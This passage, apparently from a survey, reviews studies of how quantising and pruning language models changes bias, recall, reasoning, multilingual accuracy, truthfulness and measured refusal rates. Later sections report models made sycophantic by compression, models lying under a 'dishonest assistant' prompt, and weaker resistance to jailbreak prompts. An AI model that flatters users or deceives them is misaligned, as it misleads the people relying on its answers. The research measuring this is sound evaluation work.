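In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights with five quantised versions of each. They used 13 benchmarks with about 86,000 questions. For nine of the benchmarks, the model's answer was the listed option with the highest average token probability, so every question had an answer to compare. For the other four, which were open-ended, a classifier called Llama Guard 3 labelled each response safe or unsafe.

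Compression changed many answers even where a model's overall bias score did not change significantly. On BBQ and on a word-association test, 13% to 14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased, and 21% did on FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations. After correction for multiple testing, only 11.4% of the comparisons between overall scores showed a significant change, with no general tendency towards more or less bias.

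The 21% may be too high because it depends on Llama Guard. To check the classifier, a graduate student labelled 400 responses from the three open-ended benchmarks other than FMT10K. Where Llama Guard detected a change after quantisation, the student agreed in 85% to 90% of cases on one benchmark but only 40% to 55% on the other two.

The BBQ figure needs no judge, but many of its flips were probably close calls between two people, rather than cases where a model stopped saying "can't tell". Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and on BBQ it centred on about 0.63 because the models gave almost no probability to "can't tell". With three options, 0.63 is the value for an even split between two of them.

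Answers the original model was uncertain about also changed more often on other tests, as one would expect if compression mainly changes close decisions. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed at each level of uncertainty.

| Test | Very uncertain | Somewhat uncertain | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| BiasLens (questions with role-play) | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| StereoSet | 11 | 2 | 1 |

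To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights to be either more or less certain on BBQ questions, then rounded its weights to 4 bits. The less certain the model was, the more its answers flipped. The researchers caution that the fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's certainty.

Using 8 bits instead of 4 helped much more than using a larger model. Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the overall scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. Model size had no consistent effect, even within the Qwen2.5 family.

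#### How far single groups moved

Across all the quantised models, bias in BBQ answers rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points for questions about men and fell by an average of 1.1 points for questions about short people. Some models changed much more, with a rise of 18.6 points for men in a 4-bit Qwen2.5-0.5B and a fall of 14.1 points for short people in a 4-bit Qwen2.5-14B.

Hua and colleagues say this range occurs within the same model, but the two figures come from different models. The half-billion-weight Qwen also became 17.0 points more biased in questions about women, so its large change for men is not evidence that compression affected bias differently for the two sexes. Qwen2.5-14B is a better example of opposite changes within one model. Averaged over its five quantised versions, bias fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 11.0 for Nigerians. Both changes are statistically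 significant, but they are based on only 64 and 40 questions, and Hua and colleagues picked out the groups with the largest changes, so the true differences are probably smaller.

### Passing multiple choice but failing open questions

Ferrara compared refusals, multiple-choice answers and open-ended writing at several levels of compression. The open-ended test has 320 requests in eight languages and covers 13 kinds of social group. The table gives percentages for Qwen3.6-27B, whose step-by-step reasoning was turned off for the open-ended answers.

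| Bits per weight | 16 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| BBQ questions answered correctly | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Open answers with stereotypes, judged by Qwen3-8B | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| The same answers, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |

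Refusal and BBQ accuracy barely changed, but Claude found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. Similarly, Gemma-4-31B answered about 99% of the BBQ questions correctly, but Claude found stereotypes in 27.6% of its open-ended answers at 4.9 bits and 31.7% at 2.2 bits.

This gap between the formats is robust, but the rise with compression depends on which model judges the answers. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the rate of stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B nearly doubled between 5.2 bits and 1.1. With Claude as the judge, it rose slightly and then levelled off. Claude's figures for the rate are probably more accurate, because in a check of 160 answers its verdicts matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 85%, while Qwen3-8B's did not correlate with either model's.

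Ferrara presents increased bias as the main side effect of quantisation, but the open-ended test has no result for the original 16-bit model, which may write stereotypes just as often as the compressed versions. In a smaller comparison of five other model families, Claude found stereotype rates of 20% to 30% in all of them, with no clear difference between 8-bit and 2-bit versions. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes a model very little, so the high rates at 8 bits suggest that the stereotypes were there before compression.

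A separate test, CEB, provides better evidence of a rise. Between 5.2 and 2.8 bits, the share of biased continuations from Qwen3.6-27B rose from 13.5% to 23.0% as counted by Claude, and from 3.5% to 21.9% as counted by Qwen3-8B. Each level had about 960 answers, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison covers only one model and again lacks the 16-bit original.

The stereotypes were mostly moderate. An independent judge rated 48 of the 1.1-bit version's answers, all of which Qwen3-8B had marked as stereotyped, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.83 and none reached 4. Ten answers, about a fifth, scored 0, meaning they contained no biased statement.

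Reasoning before answering roughly halved the rate of answers containing stereotypes for Qwen3.6-27B, as counted by Qwen3-8B. It made no difference for Gemma at 4.9 bits, where 18 of 480 answers contained stereotypes both with and without reasoning. Ferrara argues that reasoning helps only if the model reconsiders the stereotype while it reasons.

### Pruning and the choice of weights

Quantisation has usually changed bias less than pruning. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared four pruning methods with LLM.int8(), GPTQ and AWQ on Llama-2 and Tülu-2 models of 7 and 13 billion weights. Quantisation mostly left bias and toxicity unchanged, even at 4 bits. The pruned models began to behave clearly differently after losing 40% of their weights. As more weights were removed, they also gave fewer correct answers and more biased ones to BBQ questions whose text gives the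 answer.

Here too, average scores stayed stable while scores for particular groups changed. In Llama-2-13B, LLM.int8() raised the BBQ bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. AWQ raised the first by 10.6 points and lowered the second by 1.5. Because two quite different methods had almost the same effect, random rounding error is a less likely cause of the changes in this model.

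Xu and colleagues also tested text in African American English, which Llama-2-13B predicted less well than standard English before compression. Quantisation and pruning each raised the model's perplexity on both dialects, and the gap between the dialects did not narrow.

Rath and Maliakkal examined how the choice of weights to prune affects bias. They pruned three chat models at random, by magnitude and with Wanda, and ran each version five times on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions. The table gives results with half of the weights removed, first the share of stereotyped answers, averaged over five social categories, and then perplexity.

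| Model | Original | Random | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% / 8.9 | 32.8% / 5.5 million | 6.2% / 54 | 6.5% / 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% / 4.4 | 33.3% / 98,000 | 41.1% / 6.3 | 51.9% / 4.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% / 4.4 | 32.4% / 48 million | 33.6% / 37 | 14.4% / 5.7 |

Random pruning destroyed the models, which then picked the stereotyped person close to 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. Wanda's effect on Mistral is more worrying. It raised perplexity by only 3.5%, but the pruned model picked the stereotyped person 51.9% of the time, a relative increase of 84%. That is well above the guessing rate, so the model favoured the stereotype.

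Rath and Maliakkal call this a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves fluent language increases bias the most. At this level of pruning, that is true only of Mistral. Wanda left the stereotyped share almost unchanged in Gemma and Phi, and in Phi it did far better than magnitude pruning. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda removes weights a model needs to withhold judgement, because those weights matter little on the web text used for calibration. This would not explain why the stereotyped share barely changed in Gemma and Phi.

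A simpler explanation is that Mistral may well have chosen its correct answers by narrower margins than the other models, even before pruning. The original Mistral chose "can't tell" on 60.5% of the questions, compared with 79.8% for Phi and 92.9% for Gemma.

Removing 70% of the weights with Wanda raised the share of stereotyped answers in all three models. Of the questions that the original model had never answered with a stereotype, 48% to 59% now received at least one stereotyped answer. Rath and Maliakkal compare this with the 21% of flips in Hua and colleagues' study and conclude that pruning is much riskier than quantisation. But a question counted if it received just one stereotyped answer in five runs, which would happen on 87% of questions if a model guessed independently each time. Rath and Maliakkal's separate study of quantisation is a closer comparison. Ferrara reports that in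 this study, rounding to 3 bits made 6% to 21% of previously unbiased BBQ items stereotyped.

This kind of pruning also saved no space in their tests, since the files still stored every zeroed weight. Mistral took up 14.5 gigabytes before and after pruning.

### When compressed models look less biased

Several studies found lower bias scores after compression. Hua and colleagues cite early work by Gonçalves and Strubell in which quantisation reduced bias in BERT-type models. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that whether quantisation raises or lowers bias depends on the test. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B quantised with AWQ.

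| | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.1 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 42.6 |
| Prefers the stereotyped sentence (ideal: 50) | 73.4 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
| BBQ bias score (ideal: 0) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Toxic continuations | 88.9 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 52.4 |

At 3 bits, this model's preferences between sentences look less biased, but its BBQ answers look more biased. Not every model followed this pattern, and Qwen2.5-14B's BBQ score didn't rise under AWQ.

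Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute the weaker preference for stereotyped sentences to a general loss of confidence, because the 3-bit model gives lower probabilities to both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. But if both log-probabilities fell equally, the preference would not change. Compression must therefore change them by different amounts, and random changes of this sort push the preference towards 50%. The score then improves because the model distinguishes less well between sentences.

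The same problem affects the net score on BBQ. Rath and Maliakkal's figures for Wanda at 70% are enough to estimate it roughly.

| Model | Stereotyped share, before and after | Net score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7%, 33% | 6%, 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 28%, 41% | 17%, 8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 15%, 38% | 10%, 3% |

Heavy pruning moved all three models closer to guessing, which made them appear less biased by the net score. This was clearest in Gemma, which chose each of the three options about a third of the time.

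#### Worse text

Toxicity can also fall because compression has damaged the model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, toxicity and negative descriptions of groups fell almost to zero in heavily magnitude-pruned models because the models no longer produced language, and the classifiers labelled their output as harmless.

A loss of general ability explains less of the decline in toxicity that Marcuzzi and colleagues found. They prompted models to write toxic text about particular groups, so a model that had become worse at following instructions would look less toxic. Some heavily compressed versions did write fewer useful answers. But 4-bit GPTQ cut the share of toxic answers from Qwen2.5-14B from 56.5% to 25.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only half a point. Shorter answers did not explain the decline either.

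#### More abstentions

Bias scores can also fall because a model answers "can't tell" more often. This is why, in the example at the start of this section, the more careful model has a lower stereotyped share and net score than the careful one. The change is an improvement when the text leaves the answer open, but if the model also answers "can't tell" when the text settles the matter, it has only become less useful. Comparing results on BBQ's ambiguous and unambiguous questions would distinguish the two cases.

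Marcuzzi and colleagues report more non-answers after quantisation, but they removed empty answers and refusals before calculating the scores, so their results can't show how much abstention matters. Strong compression tended to reduce abstention where a test offered it as an explicit option. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantised models were less likely to choose "prefer not to answer" when asked to favour one group over another. With Wanda pruning at 70% sparsity, the share of "can't tell" answers fell from 93% to 34% in Gemma, from 80% to 27% in Phi and from 61% to 27% in Mistral. Abstention may explain a lower bias score in a particular checkpoint, but these studies don't show that it is a common cause.

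## Knowledge, reasoning, languages and truthfulness

People judge a compressed model's general performance by a benchmark average, which combines several abilities that compression affects unequally. A compressed model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions and still fail many more mathematics problems than the original.

### Multiple choice and mathematics

Von Rad and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. Besides AWQ, GPTQ, Wanda and SparseGPT, they tested SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. They also pruned in a 2:4 pattern, which zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights so that graphics processors can skip the zeros. Each cell in the table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Qwen2.5-7B. The last row shows distilled models of about half the size, Minitron-Width for Llama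 and Low-Rank Clone for Qwen.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Global-MMLU-Lite (many languages) | IFBench (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 / 71.8 | 76.8 / 86.7 | 30.2 / 75.6 | 56.0 / 60.5 | 28.3 / 30.0 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 61.2 / 70.8 | 73.3 / 86.6 | 22.0 / 72.2 | 54.2 / 59.1 | 28.3 / 30.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 61.4 / 70.8 | 71.6 / 86.6 | 19.8 / 72.6 | 49.3 / 59.2 | 25.3 / 27.3 |
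| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 58.8 / 71.1 | 73.1 / 85.8 | 24.0 / 74.0 | 51.5 / 58.9 | 27.3 / 28.7 |
| Wanda, 50% | 40.6 / 67.0 | 19.5 / 75.8 | 7.6 / 42.6 | 40.7 / 54.6 | 20.7 / 25.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6 / 54.3 | 4.4 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 9.2 | 31.5 / 40.5 | 12.3 / 21.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48.3 / 66.7 | 36.9 / 74.9 | 8.4 / 43.2 | 46.3 / 54.7 | 25.0 / 20.7 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3 / 55.6 | 9.3 / 41.9 | 2.4 / 6.8 | 35.8 / 44.6 | 14.7 / 22.0 |
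| Distilled | 58.0 / 64.5 | 51.6 / 64.3 | 12.4 / 15.8 | 42.5 / 53.4 | 12.7 / 27.3 |

After 4-bit rounding, Llama's MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points of the original, but it solved about a third fewer MATH-500 problems with GPTQ and a quarter fewer with AWQ. Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 3 points on MATH-500. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights fell from 67.4% to 47.8% on MATH-500 with AWQ, while its MMLU score fell by 1.5 points. The evidence on following instructions is weaker, because IFBench has only 300 prompts and most of the differences are within the margin of error.

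Von Rad and colleagues divide each compressed model's score by the original model's score. By this measure, Llama pruned by half with Wanda kept 84% of its knowledge, averaged over five multiple-choice tests, but only 40% of its reasoning. They call this difference a "knowledge bias".

The ratio also counts lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge the pruned Llama kept. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the pruned model scored 23.3% and the original 33.3%. That counts as 70% retention, although random guessing would give a score of 25%. Subtracting the guessing rate from every score lowers Llama's knowledge retention from 84% to about 72%, and on MMLU alone it is 43%. The model still retained knowledge better than reasoning, since it kept only 25% of its score on GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps.

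Reasoning scores may fall further than knowledge scores simply because a solution has several steps. If a GSM8K problem takes five steps, all of which must be correct, and errors are independent, Llama's fall from 76.8% to 19.5% would mean that its reliability on each step fell from 95% to 72%. That is a loss of about a quarter, close to the corrected loss of knowledge. Von Rad and colleagues similarly suggest that small rounding errors build up over long chains of reasoning.

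They also looked for a part of the network that reasoning depends on. They pruned only the attention weights, only the feed-forward weights, or only one half of the layers, removing just under 10% of all weights each time. Knowledge retention stayed between 93% and 97%, while reasoning retention dropped to between 10% and 21% wherever they pruned. This result is hard to interpret because the main experiment removed half of the weights and damaged reasoning less. Something besides the number of weights removed must have differed between the two experiments.

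#### Models trained to reason at length

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Von Rad and colleagues tested several of these on GSM8K, and the larger ones usually lost less accuracy when compressed.

| | Original | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.3 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
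| Qwen3-14B | 89.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.7 | 65.0 | 55.7 | 72.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 93.0 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 85.9 | 88.4 |

The 32-billion-weight model is an exception to this pattern. Its score collapsed under SparseGPT but stayed intact under Wanda, although SparseGPT gave the lower perplexity (7.9 against 8.7). The uncompressed model also scored lower than models half its size or smaller, so its answers may not have been parsed correctly. GSM8K problems are short, so these scores are weak evidence about problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found substantial losses in reasoning across several quantisation methods.

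#### Calibrating on reasoning problems

Pruned models regained some of this ability when von Rad and colleagues replaced the web text used for calibration with equal numbers of training questions from GSM8K, MATH and ARC (school science questions). With SparseGPT, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55.0%, which the paper reports as a 50% relative gain. This recovered a little under half of the score lost to pruning. Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 43.2% to 59.0%.

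The gain may be partly specific to these tests, because the calibration questions came from the same benchmarks. Both pruned models still scored close to chance on GPQA-Diamond, which contributed no calibration questions. But Llama's MMLU score rose by 8.6 points, so the gain was not limited to mathematics.

The same change did not reliably help AWQ. Llama's GSM8K score rose by 4.6 points, but Qwen's fell by 2.1. Qwen's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from 79.6% to 54.7%. The choice of text had seemed to make almost no difference to AWQ when Lin and colleagues compared medical abstracts with emails, but they measured only perplexity.

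### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A model that can no longer recall a fact may still pick it from a list. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 facts with four options per question, knows 60 of them and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 70%. If compression then erases half of the facts it knows, its expected score falls to 47.5%, which is still 68% of its original score.

In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested recall with MKQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers from memory, without options to choose from. They scored each answer by how much its words overlap with the correct answers. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after they removed half of its weights, using calibration text in the same language as the questions.

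| Language | Original | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.6 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| German | 27.0 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Spanish | 27.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Russian | 16.6 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Arabic | 9.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The pruned models lost nearly half their score in English and more in every other language shown. Some of that loss could come from badly formed answers that don't match the expected wording. Even so, the losses are much larger than we would expect if factual knowledge largely survived, as von Rad and colleagues claim.

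Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) raised concerns about stored facts before either study. In *Investigating the Impact of Compression on Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, they objected that research on compression relied on perplexity and overall accuracy. They compared pruning and quantisation on LAMA, which tests whether a model can complete factual statements. Kurz and colleagues also cite Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) on how poorly perplexity captures meaning and reasoning.

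The test format explains part of the disagreement, but the compression method also matters. Recall seems to survive 4-bit quantisation much better than pruning. In Dutta and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, which also requires written answers, quantising Llama-2-70B flipped only a few per cent of the answers. The original model and the pruning pattern matter too. Half-pruned Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its MMLU score, while Llama-3.1-8B with 2:4 pruning scored barely above guessing. The claim that facts survive compression is therefore reasonable for 4-bit quantisation, but for pruning it holds mainly for recognising facts, and only in some models.

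### Languages other than English

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression harms other languages more than English. Their multilingual score is doubtful evidence for this, because half of it comes from BBQ, the English test of social bias. After compression with SmoothQuant, for example, Llama kept 82% of its combined score but 92% of its accuracy on Global-MMLU-Lite.

Their results for each language allow a fairer comparison, since Global-MMLU-Lite includes English. With GPTQ, Llama's accuracy fell by 7.0 points in English and by an average of 6.6 in the other 14 languages. With Wanda at 50%, the drops were 11.0 and 15.6 points. These figures support the conclusion for pruning but not for 4-bit rounding. They also show no consistent extra loss for languages with little training text.

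Kurz and colleagues tested whether calibrating in the target language prevents the damage. They pruned Llama 3 and Aya 23, a family of multilingual models, with calibration text in one of seven languages. Matching the language clearly helped perplexity. Pruning Llama-3-8B with SparseGPT raised its perplexity on Arabic web text from 13.7 to 39.8 with English calibration text, but only to 19.1 with Arabic.

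Accuracy improved less reliably. Calibrating in the language of the test gave the best result in 58% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya. In Spanish reading comprehension, Llama-3-8B scored 58.8% after calibration in Spanish and 35.2% after calibration in Chinese, but on many other tests the choice of language made little difference. Kurz and colleagues found similar results with 4-bit GPTQ. Calibrating in Korean or Arabic might therefore not be enough to restore the safe answers that Al Hakim and colleagues found were lost in those languages.

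Some of these accuracy scores are questionable. The original Llama-3-8B scored 42.1% on the English reading test, while half-pruned versions scored up to 70%. Pruning is unlikely to improve reading comprehension, so the original probably scored low because of the answer format.

#### What survives inside a pruned model

To explain why perplexity and accuracy diverge, Kurz and colleagues examined the models' internal activations. They gave the original and pruned Llama the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in six languages and averaged each layer's output for each language. The directions in which these averages differ carry information about the language itself. Kurz and colleagues call everything outside those directions language-agnostic and expect it to include knowledge and reasoning.

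Calibrating in the test language reduced the error in the language-specific part, especially in the early and final layers. It hardly changed the error in the language-agnostic part, which was largest in the middle layers. On this account, calibration in German helps a pruned model produce fluent German but does not help preserve its knowledge.

Comparing the two errors needs some care because the averages for six languages can differ in only a few directions, while each layer's output has 4,096 dimensions. Even random errors would therefore fall mostly in the language-agnostic part. The stronger evidence is that the calibration language changed one error and not the other.

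In a separate test of individual neurons, pruning mainly changed how often neurons that respond to one language fired, while neurons that respond to all languages kept their usual rate. Kurz and colleagues' claim that pruning preserves language-specific features therefore holds for the dominant directions in a layer's output, but not for these rarely active neurons.

### Whether reliability follows performance

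Von Rad and colleagues also tested six aspects of reliability on 30 datasets, then correlated each with retained performance across 17 compressed checkpoints. Truthfulness, ethics and robustness to altered inputs correlated strongly with performance, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) did not correlate significantly.

With only 17 checkpoints, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.72, so fairness and privacy may be moderately related to performance. The checkpoints also come from just two original models. The result is a good reason not to infer safety from accuracy, but it does not show that the two are independent.

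Some component scores are also fragile. AWQ lowered Llama's fairness score to 68% of the original, but nearly all of the drop came from one dataset on predicting people's income, and the model's score on stereotypes barely changed. Under GPTQ, Llama's resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals fell from 87% to 37%, but the classifier behind that figure agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 answers. Several safety figures are also identical to two decimal places across different models and tests, which may point to copying errors.

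### Truthfulness

Truthfulness depends partly on knowledge, which may be why it rises and falls with performance. Von Rad and colleagues report separate scores for questions that a model answers from memory and claims that it checks against supplied evidence. Llama's score on questions from memory fell from 51.8 to about 48 with 4-bit rounding, and to between 34 and 41 with half its weights pruned. Its claim-checking score stayed level or rose in all of these versions.

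Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, studied rounding in more detail. They asked models whether simple statements were true, such as that a city is in a given country, then negated the statements or joined them with "and" or "or". They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. It includes two 2-bit variants of AQLM, one with a single shared list of weight values and one with two lists.

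| | Simple statements judged correctly | Negated statements judged correctly | TruthfulQA answers that were true | TruthfulQA answers that were informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95.1 | 91.8 | 59.6 | 23.3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 96.8 | 93.4 | 59.2 | 23.7 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, one list | 85.1 | 92.0 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, two lists | 68.5 | 49.4 | 56.2 | 29.1 |

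At 4 bits, little changed for this model. At 2 bits, one variant judged negated statements no better than chance, while the other did almost as well as the original. The paper's text says the opposite variant failed, so it is unclear which one to avoid. Larger models were less affected, and Llama-3.1-70B still judged 97% of simple statements correctly at 2 bits. Even at 4 bits, though, AWQ lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on statements joined with "and" from 91.8% to 73.7%, while GPTQ did not.

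The share of true answers on TruthfulQA is misleading by itself, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. One of the 2-bit versions was as truthful as the original and much more informative. Fu and colleagues also tried DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of different layers. It raised the AWQ version's combined score for truth and information from 13.9 to 17.5, above the original's 16.5 without DoLa. But it also raised the original's score to 24.1, so it did not close the gap between the two models.

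### Confidence, sycophancy and deception

A model's confidence matches its accuracy if, for example, 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. Compression could make the two diverge without changing accuracy. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that a 3-bit model assigned lower probabilities to sentences, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, so the lower confidence may have been justified.

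One way to estimate a model's confidence is to sample several answers and see how far they agree. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a small check of this kind, in which Mistral-7B answered 30 TruthfulQA questions ten times each at 4 bits and at 8 bits. Under a strict definition of similarity, all ten answers formed a single group for two questions in both versions. Under a looser definition, they did so for 19 questions at 4 bits but only eight at 8 bits. The paper considers the strict definition more meaningful and concludes that 4-bit rounding does not distort its results. However, the looser definition would make the 4-bit model appear far more certain. The check did not compare agreement with accuracy, so it cannot show whether that certainty was justified.

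Pruning can also affect how accurately a model describes its own abilities. When von Rad and colleagues tested this, Llama scored 52.5% before compression, 56.3% with AWQ and 13.2% after Wanda pruned half of its weights. Qwen's score fell only from 74.2% to 68.2% with the same pruning. The test does not cover whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user rather than tell the truth. There seems to be no dedicated study of how ordinary compression affects it, but von Rad and colleagues' truthfulness score includes a measure of how well models avoid it. All 17 compressed checkpoints scored lower than their originals on that measure, with Llama falling from 3.7 to 2.8 under AWQ and to 3.1 after Wanda pruned half its weights. This consistent decline suggests that compression may make models more sycophantic. However, the paper does not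 define the scale, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Removing selected weights can reduce sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave in to the user on 57.4% of questions when the user endorsed a wrong option or doubted a correct answer. Pruning weights chosen for their role in this behaviour lowered the rate to 37.5%, and the rate fell by a similar amount on a dataset not used to choose the weights. Pruning the same number of weights at random appears to have left the rate unchanged. This result, like Si and colleagues' result on pruning for safety, does not extend to pruning for efficiency.

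To test for deception, Fu and colleagues put instructions such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies" before the true-or-false questions. Quantised models often gave false answers under these prompts, but their answers stayed stable under honest or neutral ones. Their internal activations still separated true statements from false ones, as in the original models, so quantisation had not erased the knowledge. But a model that lies on request is following its instructions, and an original model may do the same. The result would show damage from compression only if the original models lied less often under the same prompts. The test also does not measure unprompted lying.

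## When the measuring instrument changes with compression

Most of the changes described so far are differences between the original model's score and the compressed checkpoint's. Both scores come from an instrument, such as a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or a rule for scoring multiple-choice answers, and every instrument makes errors. If compression changes the instrument's error rate, the score can change even when the behaviour stays the same. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) estimates how much this matters.

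### How an unchanged model can seem to refuse less

Abbas and colleagues write the measured change as the true change plus the change in the instrument's error. For a refusal detector, the error depends on two numbers. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real refusals that it flags. Specificity, $c$, is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. If a model really refuses at rate $\pi$, the measured rate is

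$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Writing $o$ for the original model and $q$ for the quantised one, the measured change is

$$m_q - m_o = (s_o + c_o - 1)(\pi_q - \pi_o) + (s_q - s_o)\,\pi_q - (c_q - c_o)(1-\pi_q)$$

If the detector has the same error rates on both models, the last two terms are zero, and the measured change is the true change multiplied by $s_o + c_o - 1$. This factor is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect detector that does better than chance, so constant error rates can shrink a change but cannot create or reverse one. Error rates that differ between the models can create or reverse a change, as the table shows for a detector with 95% specificity.

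| Case | True refusal | Sensitivity | Measured refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fall, constant detector | 90%, then 80% | 95%, then 95% | 86%, then 77% |
| No change, detector gets worse | 90%, then 90% | 95%, then 85% | 86%, then 77% |
| Real fall, detector gets better | 90%, then 80% | 85%, then 95% | 77%, then 77% |
| Smaller fall, detector gets better | 90%, then 85% | 85%, then 95% | 77%, then 81.5% |

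A real 10-point fall and no real change can produce the same measurements. A real fall can also be measured as no change or as a rise.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction for known error rates:

$$\pi = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The correction requires each model's own error rates. Applying the original model's 95% sensitivity to the unchanged checkpoint in the table would give an estimated true refusal rate of 80%, increasing the spurious fall from 9 points to 10.

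*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a language model acting as judge scored it 12.7 points lower because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points. These two models are unrelated, however. A compressed checkpoint usually writes much more like its original than Gemma writes like Qwen, so a judge's error should differ less between the checkpoint and its original.

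### Refusals that keyword lists miss

Keyword detectors are especially vulnerable, because a model can refuse without using any of the listed phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a widely used list of 31 phrases with human judgements of 200 responses from 32 models. The list caught 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged four of the other 106 responses. At these error rates, a true 10-point change in the refusal rate would show up as about 5 points, even if compression left the error rates unchanged.

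Compression can change how a model phrases its refusals. In Kadadekar's failing checkpoints, for example, refusals began in more varied ways. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on detectors in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, although they compressed the key-value cache, not the weights. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after a long stretch of filler text, and discarded about 70% of the cache. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% by keyword count but stayed at about 99% according to a classifier. A person checked 56 responses on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53.

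For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the keyword count fell by 57 points while the classifier's result did not change. This gap between the measures disappeared without the filler text, and also with a method that keeps the parts of the cache the model attends to most. On another set of harmful requests, both measures fell by 4.5 points.

### Checking refusals against human labels

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, each in 16-bit, LLM.int8() and 4-bit NF4 versions. All received the same 520 requests from AdvBench. Their first refusal detector searched the first 200 characters of each response for 30 phrases. It missed refusals with a curly apostrophe in words such as "can't" and refusals that came after a long preamble, so the researchers fixed both faults.

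Two people then labelled 100 responses, 90 of them to harmful requests. Measured against these 90 labels, the corrected detector found 80% of the refusals, and 80% of the responses it flagged were refusals.

To extend the small set of labels to all 12,480 responses, Abbas and colleagues sorted the responses into four groups by whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether Llama Guard rated the response safe. They used the labels to estimate the share of refusals and of harmful answers in each group, then weighted these shares by the size of each group at each precision to get the human-calibrated rates in the table.

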